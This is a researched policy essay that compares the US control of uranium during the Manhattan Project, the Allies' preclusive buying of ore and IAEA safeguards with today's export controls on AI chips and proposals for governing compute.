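# Nuclear Export Controls as a Model for Governing AI Chips: The Manhattan Project and the Zangger Trigger List

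## Why governments try to control a physical input

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods may leave its territory, who may receive them and for what purpose. Governments have used them since the 1940s to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to limit China's access to the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Both are forms of supply-side control, which limits what others can build by restricting the materials and equipment they can obtain. The method suits projects that depend on a physical input that is scarce and hard to make, such as the few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, or the building full of specialised processors needed to train a large AI model.

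### From uranium ore to a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons as they split, which keeps the reaction going. The two most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number identifies the isotope, a version of the element with a particular mass. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, and cannot be used directly in a weapon.

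There are two routes to the material for a nuclear weapon, and both start with mined uranium ore. Mills process the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. On the uranium route, a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning the gas in long chains of centrifuges. The most common power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 2 and 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and levels above 80 percent are more useful for weapons. The same kind of plant can make both reactor fuel and weapons material. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, warned that many commercial enrichment plants could, if reconfigured, make enough material for hundreds of weapons a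 year. A country with an enrichment plant can also more than double its output of weapon-grade uranium by feeding the plant reactor fuel instead of natural uranium.

The plutonium route does not need enrichment. Inside a reactor, neutrons turn part of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. Operators who want plutonium for weapons take the fuel out after a short time, because longer exposure builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. Nuclear agreements call the substances at the start of these chains source material and those at the end special fissionable material. Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium (what enrichment leaves behind) and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into another bomb material, uranium-233. Special fissionable material is plutonium, uranium-233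 and enriched uranium.

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that making the fissile material was the hardest stage of acquiring a nuclear weapon. Someone who has the material still has to build a weapon with explosives, electronics and a source of neutrons to start the reaction at the right moment, and then fit it to an aircraft or missile. The Office also held that the basic principles of weapon design had been public for decades and that no government could control them.

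An experiment in the 1960s gives some support to that view. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, an American weapons laboratory, asked two young physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. They finished a plutonium design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, according to declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2025). The weapon was too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. A veteran designer later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

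The same veteran, James Frank, doubted that just any three physicists could have designed a bomb, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and could use the laboratory's computers. They also built nothing, and much of weapons work depends on skills that people learn only by practice. Still, a customs officer can stop reactor equipment at the border, but not talent or published physics. In the project's own cost estimate, plutonium production was the major expense. To make 50 kilograms, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's 1967 summary report listed two major technical problems for a country that wanted a small stockpile, with manufacturing the material first and design second.

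Computers are the scarce equipment in AI, but they were a low priority for nuclear export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that a country did not need advanced computers to design a first-generation bomb. Strict limits on exporting them would therefore matter much less than limits on the technology for making nuclear material.

### From chip factory to trained model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms (the procedures a computer follows to learn from the data) and computing power, or compute. Of these, only compute comes from hardware made in factories.

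The supply chain starts with a company that designs an AI chip, a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models. A fabrication plant then makes the chip by printing layers of tiny circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. A few companies dominate chip design, printing machines and fabrication. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, where thousands work together as one system and use a lot of electricity.

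A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which are useless at first. In a training run, the computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, images or other data. The product is a file containing the final weights, which a thief or a customer can copy. Running the model once takes far less computing than training it did, but models can serve millions of users, and by 2024 this everyday use took most of the world's AI compute.

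Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip; the two relate as distance does to speed. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Take a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Working alone at full speed, it would need

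10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>11</sup> seconds,

or about 3,200 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about 116 days, and somewhat longer in practice, since no data centre keeps every chip fully busy.

The growth in computing power used to train AI explains the interest in hardware. Sastry and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted hundreds of billions of dollars in newly announced spending on data centres. Compute doesn't measure everything AI can do, since some specialised systems achieve impressive results with much less of it. But officials can count chips, trace them and keep them from a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. This difference is the core of Sastry and colleagues'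 case for governing AI through compute.

### Licences, denial and conditional supply

Governments usually keep goods from a foreign buyer by requiring an export licence, which a seller must get before a listed item can leave the country. The seller tells the licensing office what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. The office can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The United States began requiring these licences for uranium in 1943, during the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb.

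Denial is supply-side control in which the buyer is refused the item. The American chip rules of October 2022, for example, barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Under conditional supply, the buyer can have the item if it accepts conditions such as inspection. The standard example is the 1974 guidelines of the Zangger Committee, a group of states that export nuclear goods. According to *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a buyer outside the main nuclear treaty must promise not to make explosives, accept international inspection, and impose the same terms on anyone it re-exports the goods to.

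Denial requires no commitments from the buyer, so it works only while no other seller steps in and the buyer cannot make the item at home. Conditional supply keeps the trade going and gives the buyer less reason to build its own industry, but someone has to keep checking whether the buyer is honouring its commitments. Both methods are vulnerable to diversion, the moving of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user or use. Both are also hard to apply to dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses as well as uses in weapons or other controlled activities, because a licensing officer cannot tell from the item itself how it will be used. Examples include high-strength alloys, precision machine tools and specialised furnaces.

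### What safeguards do

In the nuclear trade, checking is the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. It uses accounting, measurement and inspection, together called safeguards, to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Safeguards deter diversion but do not physically prevent it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* describes this deterrence as working "through the risk of early detection" and concedes that absolute assurance is not possible.

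The work starts when a state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives inspectors the design of each plant so they can work out where to measure. Full accounting begins once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, rather than at the mine. From then on, the operator keeps books much as a warehouse does. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships out 80. The books should show 520. If a physical count finds 517, 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders and liquids, a small gap may only reflect imprecise instruments or residue in the pipes, and inspectors have to judge whether these can fully explain it. Reactors are easier to check because fuel rods come in units that a person can count.

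Accounting records can be false, so inspectors weigh items, take samples and test them independently. Between visits, cameras record what moves, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Each measure is meant to counter a form of cheating that the agency expects, such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Under the broadest kind of safeguards agreement, material leaving peaceful use "for purposes unknown" counts as diversion, even if inspectors find no bomb. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

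The agency uses a threshold called the significant quantity to decide how much missing material should worry an inspector. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming the necessary plants already exist and the other parts are ready.

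| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |

The 25 kilograms is the mass of the uranium-235 alone. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains that much, as does 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent.

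A bomb can require less material than these figures, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the agency's number, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says an advanced weapons programme may need as little as 3.5. The agency's figure is better understood as a way to set how often inspectors visit. They must come often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would therefore require roughly twice as many inspections from an agency that Moore calls chronically underfunded, which makes the choice of figure political as well as technical.

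These checks work only if inspectors have access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In July 2025, after the war in June, it reminded Iran by letter that the check of its declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Almost a year later, inspectors still could not visit the sites affected by the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). A state can also build a plant in secret. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment thought such secret production was probably a greater danger than diversion from inspected plants.

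### Two classes of state

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, members must accept inspection unless they are nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and testing a device later would not change its status. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

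Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others get them. The treaty does not require them to accept inspections at home, though they may offer the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of facilities to choose from. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. Suppliers who had promised this could hardly refuse all sales, so Article III.2 makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

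### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

The best-known advocates of the comparison run AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict their use, as Quartz reported. Altman told a summit in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, one able to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was citing the Cold War, when the agency policed civilian nuclear energy while Washington and Moscow built up their arsenals. According to SiliconANGLE's summary (2026), he argued that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. Researchers on compute are more interested in the physical input. Sastry and colleagues, who devote an appendix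 to the similarities between compute and uranium, want to use chips the way nuclear officials use uranium and plutonium, as something they can find, count and withhold.

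## Uranium export licences during the Manhattan Project

At the start of 1943 uranium was still an ordinary commercial chemical in the United States. Potters and glassmakers used it as a colouring, and for about twenty years before the war American industry had used more than 100 tons of uranium oxide a year. The Manhattan Project wanted all of it, but its officers could not explain why without revealing the bomb programme. That spring the Soviet Union, then an American ally, bought uranium through a New York broker under US export licences.

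Officials and dealers described these sales in the House Un-American Activities Committee's *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950). They were recalling events from six or seven years earlier and sometimes contradicted one another, so the letters and shipping papers that investigators collected are better evidence than their testimony.

Three civilian agencies had a say in such a sale. The War Production Board controlled the use of materials inside the country, the Board of Economic Warfare issued export licences, and the Lend-Lease Administration, which supplied America's allies, reviewed Soviet orders. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project under General Leslie Groves, had no public role and used the War Production Board as cover. Lawrence Burman, a chemical engineer who had handled rare metals there, joined the District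 in November 1942 but still posed as a War Production Board employee when dealing with uranium companies.

### Order M-285 and the first sale

On 26 January 1943 the War Production Board issued order M-285, which barred the use of uranium compounds in glass, ceramics and pottery. Dealers could still sell uranium for other purposes. The order contained no rule on exports, so a foreign buyer needed only the export licence required for all goods leaving the country.

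Two days later the Soviet Government Purchasing Commission in Washington wrote to Chematar, a small chemical broker in New York, asking for 220 pounds of uranium oxide, 220 pounds of uranium nitrate and 25 pounds of uranium metal. The letter arrived on 1 February. Hermann Rosenberg, who handled the request, had never been asked for uranium before. He had started phoning suppliers on 29 January, probably after a call from the Soviets, and had asked the War Production Board's New York office about the rules. According to his note of the answer, if the Soviets wanted the uranium for war use, "this order definitely does not apply".

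The commission had also written to Lend-Lease. William Moore, an official there, replied on 15 February that uranium was "a critical item" and asked exactly how it would be used. The Soviets said they needed the oxide and nitrate for military medicine and the metal to harden steel for gun barrels. Burman later testified that steelmakers had considered uranium for alloys, although other metals worked much better.

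In early March Rosenberg checked the rules again. The War Production Board suggested he also try the Army engineers in New York, where he reached Colonel Thomas Crenshaw, the officer in charge of buying uranium for the bomb. Crenshaw told him uranium was not the engineers' business and sent him back to the Board, which passed him on to Lend-Lease. Moore approved the sale and wrote on 8 March that it now needed only "the usual export license". The Soviets had the licence by 11 March. On 23 March the S. W. Shattuck Chemical Company of Denver shipped 200 pounds of oxide and 220 pounds of nitrate to a Soviet colonel at an airfield in Great Falls, Montana, a staging post for American aid flown to the Soviet Union through Alaska. Air Force files contained a receipt from Alaska, dated 5 April, with Russian initials.

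Order M-285 failed here because it covered only the industries that normally used uranium, and not a foreign government that wanted it for a military purpose. The officials Rosenberg consulted read the order correctly and told him it did not apply.

Groves gave his version in a letter of 18 November 1946, which an investigator read to the House Un-American Activities Committee. He wrote that the District had tried to stop the shipment but gave up when it found that the sale was already "completely arranged". Shortly afterwards, the District arranged for a ban on uranium exports and for other agencies to report every uranium inquiry to it. Groves believed that these measures had stopped later shipments, "insofar as we know".

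The new arrangement depended more on cooperation than on law. Burman admitted the District could not legally have forced Shattuck to stop selling. Groves knew of no rule that required his signature on an export licence, and said he had never seen one.

### The second order and the Canadian gap

After the first sale, the District began buying up the uranium on the American market, a small part of a much larger effort to buy ore. Vitro, a Pittsburgh company, bought odd lots from potteries and chemical dealers to keep the District's name out of the deals. The District also bought the uranium that the Belgian producers held in the United States, and Shattuck's president agreed to refuse foreign orders.

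Meanwhile, the Soviets had made another request, asking Chematar on 19 March for several tons of uranium compounds. Shattuck, which was still taking Soviet orders, offered 500 pounds each of oxide and nitrate. On 14 April Moore told the Soviets that Lend-Lease had refused the licence. Three days later Crenshaw suggested offering them ferro-uranium, a steelmaking alloy, instead. He told the committee that if they wanted to do research on metals, "that should have been just the thing for them", and recalled hearing that they did not want it. Phillip Merritt, a geologist who bought uranium for the District, believed that the alloy on offer was useless, so the Soviets could have had an innocent reason to turn it down. Their refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the stated use was false.

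Groves then reversed himself and agreed to let the licence for 500 pounds of each compound go ahead, according to a Lend-Lease letter of 23 April. He testified on 7 December 1949 that he had thought there was no such uranium left to buy. If the Soviets found some, he would learn of a stock his own buyers had missed and stop the shipment. Later in the same testimony he denied that anyone on the project had knowingly consented to a licence, but the letter supports his first account. Shattuck had withdrawn its offer on 22 April. When the Soviets complained that they were having trouble finding a supplier, the general in charge at Lend-Lease "only smiled".

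Rosenberg found one within a day. On 23 April he visited the Canadian Radium & Uranium Corporation, a New York company that sold the output of the Eldorado mine in northern Canada. Its vice president told him the company could make at least 1,000 pounds of each compound within two or three weeks. On 27 April Rosenberg advised the Soviets to have their licence amended, and two days later they had a new version listing the Canadian product and prices. The uranium left Port Hope, Ontario, on 21 May and passed through Great Falls on 10 June. Investigators did not find a Soviet receipt, but Burman confirmed with the Canadian authorities that the shipment had gone out under a Canadian export licence.

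Groves, Merritt and Burman all said they first heard of this shipment from the committee, in or around 1948. The licence that Groves had approved as a test had been used for a real export. The committee could not establish who at the Board of Economic Warfare had amended it. Merritt agreed that if he had seen the amendment, he would probably have realised at once that the Soviets had found a supply.

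The District thought it had closed off the Canadian supply too. In February Crenshaw had told the sales company to answer one large inquiry by saying it had only experimental quantities. A contract dated 27 March then gave the District the first right to buy the company's uranium for a year. But the committee's lawyer learned in January 1950 that the contract had probably not taken effect until after 12 May, and the company had the Soviet order by 1 May. Although Canada was an ally with reason to help, the Americans were relying on a private sales agent to turn away business. By August the company was telling Rosenberg that it could no longer quote for uranium, and in January 1944 the Canadian government took over the mine. Smugglers of AI chips exploit a similar gap when they order through a shell company in a permitted country.

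### Metal, heavy water and a purchase by the Treasury

A separate licence, issued in April 1943, covered the 25 pounds of uranium metal from the first inquiry. Groves supported it because the District had not yet made good metal and wanted to find out whether anyone else could. A New York dealer spent about a year and a half trying to fill the order. A laboratory in Cleveland eventually made him about 4.5 pounds, but the quality was so poor that the District let him send the Soviets one kilogram in mid-1944.

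The Soviets also bought heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and can slow the neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction continues. They asked Chematar for 1,000 grams in August 1943. Rosenberg searched trade directories and found the Stuart Oxygen Company of San Francisco, which told him that it had been selling heavy water since 1934. The shipment left San Francisco on 30 October, Moore approved the export in November, and someone signed for it in Russian in Alaska on 13 December. The 41 pounds given in some reports was the weight of the packed box, and the contents weighed about 2.2 pounds. Another 100 grams went to the purchasing commission in February 1945. Heavy water was on open sale even though Groves's officers had spent months tracking down uranium. When the committee asked Groves about the licence, he could not imagine anyone granting it and doubted that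 there had been any heavy water in the country to buy.

The least conspicuous sale was to the US government itself. In March 1944 the Soviets asked Lend-Lease for about 63 tons of assorted chemicals, and the ninth item on the list was 45 pounds of uranium nitrate. The Treasury, which did some of Lend-Lease's buying, invited bids and bought the nitrate from Eastman Kodak. It left Oregon by ship for Vladivostok in October. Kodak reported that it had sold the nitrate to the Treasury, and because the rules did not require advance notice of a domestic sale, the District saw nothing unusual. Merritt learned during the hearings of January 1950 where the nitrate had gone.

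The known sales add up to 700 pounds of oxide, 765 pounds of nitrate and the kilogram of metal. By the witnesses' rough figures of 80 percent uranium in the oxide and 50 percent in the nitrate, these sales contained about 430 kilograms of natural uranium, less than a twentieth of today's significant quantity. Groves told the House Un-American Activities Committee that the quantities were too small for even an experimental reactor, but conceded that any amount would help with research on the chemistry. The Soviets also asked the Army for much larger amounts, 8 tons each of two uranium compounds, which it refused in March and April 1943 and again in April 1944.

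### Major Jordan's charges

The public hearings followed much wider accusations by George Racey Jordan, a former Air Corps major who had handled Soviet freight at Great Falls. He alleged that Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's close adviser, had helped send atomic material and secret papers to Moscow. Time reported that Jordan's story concerned shipments in 1944, whereas the licences dated from the spring of 1943. The Air Force searched its freight records for 1944 and found no uranium or heavy water. The committee's senior investigator said Hopkins's name had never come up in his inquiries, and Groves denied any dealings with Hopkins.

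Jordan also claimed that Soviet couriers carried secret papers through Great Falls in suitcases, and this claim had some support. Another investigator told the committee that a former employee of the purchasing commission had helped pack one such pouch with secret industrial and military material. That testimony does not connect Hopkins with the uranium, and the uranium sales are well documented without Jordan's account.

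### What a refusal reveals

Groves testified that he let the first sale go through because blocking it would have alerted the Soviets to uranium's importance and led people in Washington to ask why his office could block it. Burman gave the same explanation. He thought that even the delay must have surprised Lend-Lease, because officials were suddenly taking such an interest in a very small order.

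When a buyer asks for a material that a government secretly values, the government must either give some of it up or refuse and confirm that it matters. Small orders are the hardest to refuse discreetly. The Army could plausibly claim that it could not spare 16 tons, but 420 pounds was trivial in a market that had used more than 100 tons a year.

Even claiming a shortage could arouse suspicion. On 5 March 1943 a captain in the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, who was helping with the larger Soviet request, wrote to the purchasing commission that one producer could make about 4,000 pounds of uranium nitrate a month and had a considerable stock of ore. Four days later an Army colonel wrote to the same commission that nobody could guarantee a delivery date for the nitrate, even in small quantities. Anyone who compared the two letters had reason to suspect that the Americans wanted the uranium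 for themselves.

The secrecy may have protected little by then. Groves also testified that he knew of Soviet spying on the project within about a month of taking charge in September 1942. If the spies were effective, Moscow would have learned little from a refused licence, and the risk of gossip in Washington was probably the better reason for caution. American chip controls do not face this problem in the same form, because the government publishes its rules and openly says that advanced chips matter.

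In April 1944, after the Soviets had appealed directly to the Secretary of War, the staff of one Army office recommended studying whether to release a small amount of uranium, rather than simply approving or refusing the request. They thought a release might lead to collaboration or bring in information, and they wanted to know more about what the Soviets intended to do with the uranium. This was a limited early form of conditional supply. The Secretary refused the request ten days later, citing insufficient supplies.

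### Secrecy and patents

The project also tried to avoid drawing attention through its own purchases. Wartime factories filled orders by priority rating, and an unusually high rating would have made people curious. According to the Manhattan District's (1947) official history of the priorities programme, the District therefore kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction, but obtained special authority to give individual orders the top rating. The project's uranium contracts used code names so that the clerks who paid the bills would not know what they were paying for. In the contract with the Canadian company's agent, for example, black uranium oxide was P56 and uranium nitrate was L33.

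The government also tried to control the inventions by secretly seeking a monopoly on the patent rights to everything used in making nuclear weapons and nuclear energy (*Patenting the bomb*, 2008). An inventor normally has to publish an invention to patent it, but existing law already allowed some patents to stay secret. No law yet dealt with atomic bombs, so the project's administrators improvised with the legal tools they had, and they expected the patents to help them control the technology after the war. *Patenting the bomb* concludes that patents now seem an inadequate, and perhaps unnecessary, way to control such weapons. A patent holder can sue a company that copies an invention, but a lawsuit will not stop a foreign government from building a reactor on its own soil.

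## The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

Patents and export licences applied only where American law did, and the richest uranium ore known in the 1940s was in the Belgian Congo. To keep that ore from other countries, the United States and Britain had to buy it themselves. Buying a material so that others cannot, whether or not the buyer has a use for it, is called preclusive buying. The Allies also did this with Spanish and Portuguese tungsten, which Germany needed for machine tools and armour-piercing shells.

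Buying up the supply is an expensive way to deny a material to rivals, since the buyer has to reach every mine before they do and keep paying as prospectors find new ones. The Allies tried this and two cheaper methods. A right of first refusal costs little until the mine's owner finds another customer, and a friendly government may agree to ban exports from its own deposits without selling anything.

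### The survey and the Trust

General Groves did not know at first how much uranium the world had, because few people had looked for it before the war. His office began a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area Project, whose staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The United States turned out to have a useful supply of its own. The Manhattan Project obtained 2,698,000 pounds of uranium oxide from American vanadium mills, mainly by treating their waste, according to Chenoweth's *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (1997).

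On 13 June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore jointly, and Groves became its chairman. The Trust answered to the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw the wartime atomic partnership. Groves deposited $37.5 million for the Trust in a secret account, and the Nuclear Museum attributes this arrangement to a wish to avoid oversight by Congress.

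The Trust's most important contract came three months later. Spaak (1944) set out the terms on 26 September in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. The company that mined uranium in the Congo would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The two governments would have first refusal of all Congolese uranium and thorium until the delivery was complete and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but needed the two governments' agreement before using any of it as a source of energy. In return, the governments would help the company get the materials to reopen its mine and give Belgium a share in any commercial power they produced from the ore.

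The purchase of uranium ore from the Congo both supplied the bomb project and kept the ore from everyone else. The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from the book *Spies in the Congo*, says the United States aimed to keep the ore first from Germany and later from the Soviet Union. For two further contracts in 1945, the sellers insisted on a gold clause, which protects a price against a fall in the value of the currency. American law did not allow one, so the United States paid a 15 percent premium on its share instead.

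The agreement was a military secret, but Moscow probably knew about it. Donald Maclean, First Secretary at the British Embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent, and State Department (1947) papers show him handling correspondence about the Belgian deal in January 1947. A year later, Belgium itself disclosed the arrangement. *The Chargé in Belgium (Millard) to the Secretary of State* (1948) reports that Spaak had told his ambassador in Moscow to inform the Soviet foreign ministry that Congolese uranium was at American and British disposal.

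### Brazil, India and Sweden

The effort to buy thorium was aimed more purely at keeping it from other countries, because nobody yet had a bomb that used the uranium-233 made from it. Thorium came mostly from monazite, a heavy sand found in Brazil and India. On 17 February 1945 the American Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, raised the subject with President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil. Groves (1945) recorded in *Memorandum by the Commanding General, Manhattan Engineer District (Groves)* that Stettinius asked for the monazite "for industrial purposes". The pretext was plausible, since the United States had bought all of Brazil's monazite exports for the previous five years. The Americans and British actually wanted Brazil to promise that it would sell to nobody else without their consent.

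Brazil signed an agreement that July, but according to Gullion's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the United States had received no thorium under it by the summer of 1947. The Brazilians wanted to renegotiate the price and get technical help and some processing facilities of their own. They also said their Senate would have to ratify any new agreement, but the Americans wanted a secret one. Gullion noted that Washington could withhold aid and credits as pressure or increase them as an inducement. Later that year the United States gave notice that it would use its option to extend the existing agreement.

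Britain handled the effort in India. By December 1945, mining in the state of Travancore had stopped while negotiations continued, and monazite exports were under full control. The Trust was also trying to secure all of Portugal's uranium. Groves thought the deposits there were large enough to support extensive experimental work by whichever country controlled them.

Sweden had large amounts of uranium in low-grade shale, and the United States and Britain wanted it to commit to exporting none without their consent. Johnson, the American minister in Stockholm, took the matter up there in July 1945. *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* reports that the Swedes were ready to control their uranium immediately, which they could do under existing law by withholding export licences, but did not want to bind themselves to the two countries. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, read the Allied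 draft and remarked that it went "a long way". Johnson, who wrote that "we danced warily around the subject of Russia", replied that Sweden could later relax a purely national system, and that the known presence of uranium might tempt another power to put the country under extreme pressure.

Three years later the Americans were short of uranium and considered asking Sweden for some. In *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Matthews advised that Sweden would keep its 1945 commitments but would not sell uranium to the United States as long as Sweden remained neutral. The publisher's description of *Gathering rare ores* (1986), Jonathan Helmreich's history of the Allies' efforts to acquire uranium, calls those efforts "dollar diplomacy". But the Swedish government kept its uranium at home for reasons other than money, so the Allies did not have to buy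 it to keep it from other countries.

### What the Trust controlled in December 1945

On 3 December 1945, Groves told the American Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, how much of the world's uranium the Combined Development Trust's countries controlled (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). He called all the figures rough approximations.

| What Groves counted | Under the Trust's countries | Elsewhere |
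|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing uranium | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that could open early on commercial terms | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade deposits that could open in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Writers often repeat the 97 percent as a share of all the uranium then known, as the historian Michael Gordin does in *How Long Until Armageddon?* The Nuclear Museum calls it a share of the world's ore. Groves was counting only what existing producers were turning out. Most figures for the concentration of advanced chip making today are also shares of current production.

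A share of production is a poor guide to whether a rival can build a bomb, because a bomb project needs a certain amount of uranium, however large the market is. Groves considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest practicable working stock. If the producing countries turned out 1,000 tons a year, the 3 percent outside the Trust would be 30 tons, and a rival that got all of it would have 100 tons in less than four years without opening a mine. The Congo contract alone covered roughly fifteen times Groves's minimum.

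The 35 percent figure was a better guide to Soviet prospects because it did not rest on the assumption that a government would mine uranium only at a reasonable price. Groves understood this, writing that Soviet ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". But a government that wants an atomic bomb badly enough may well disregard them, as his own project had when it was in a hurry. He also told Patterson that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium.

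The Combined Policy Committee discussed the report that month. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, members heard that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would require "a revolution in extraction technique", and Groves said there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The committee then reaffirmed its policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits. Patterson saw no alternative until the powers could agree on a wider arrangement. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, leaving nothing there for a later buyer.

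The comfort about extraction did not last long. In 1948, according to the State Department's *Atomic Energy* file on Sweden, a member of the Swedish atomic energy committee told a British visitor that his country had solved the problem of getting uranium from its low-grade shale, "at least in principle". The pilot plant kept running into difficulties, and a planned small plant would produce only about nine tons of uranium a year, but the Swedes thought that was enough for one reactor.

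Norway also turned to its own ore after it asked Britain for five tons of uranium metal for a small reactor and Britain refused, pleading a shortage. According to the State Department's *The British Embassy to the Department of State*, the Norwegians then proposed to mine deposits in southern Norway, from which they hoped to get 10 to 20 tons of oxide, and asked Britain to purify it. Britain had lost little by refusing the metal, because it still controlled purification, which Norway could not easily manage alone.

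### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The Soviet project began with very little uranium, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Trust. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) describes how Soviet scientists had to prospect for the metal themselves after the Bolsheviks suppressed private mining. They needed a practical use for uranium to justify the cost of mining it, but they needed more uranium to find one. Stalin's purges removed some of their colleagues and patrons. By the end of 1940 they had 1.5 tons. The known deposits, mostly around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, were scattered and poor, and the German invasion of 1941 stopped the search.

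Stalin took up the bomb project seriously in autumn 1942. Prospectors made a large search for uranium in 1943 and 1944 but found nothing new. Late in the war the secret police, the NKVD, took over the mines and forced prisoners from its labour camps to work in them. In spring 1945 the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore. Most of such ore is rock. At Tiuia-Muiun, the oldest Soviet mine, the ore had contained between 0.14 and 4.52 percent uranium oxide.

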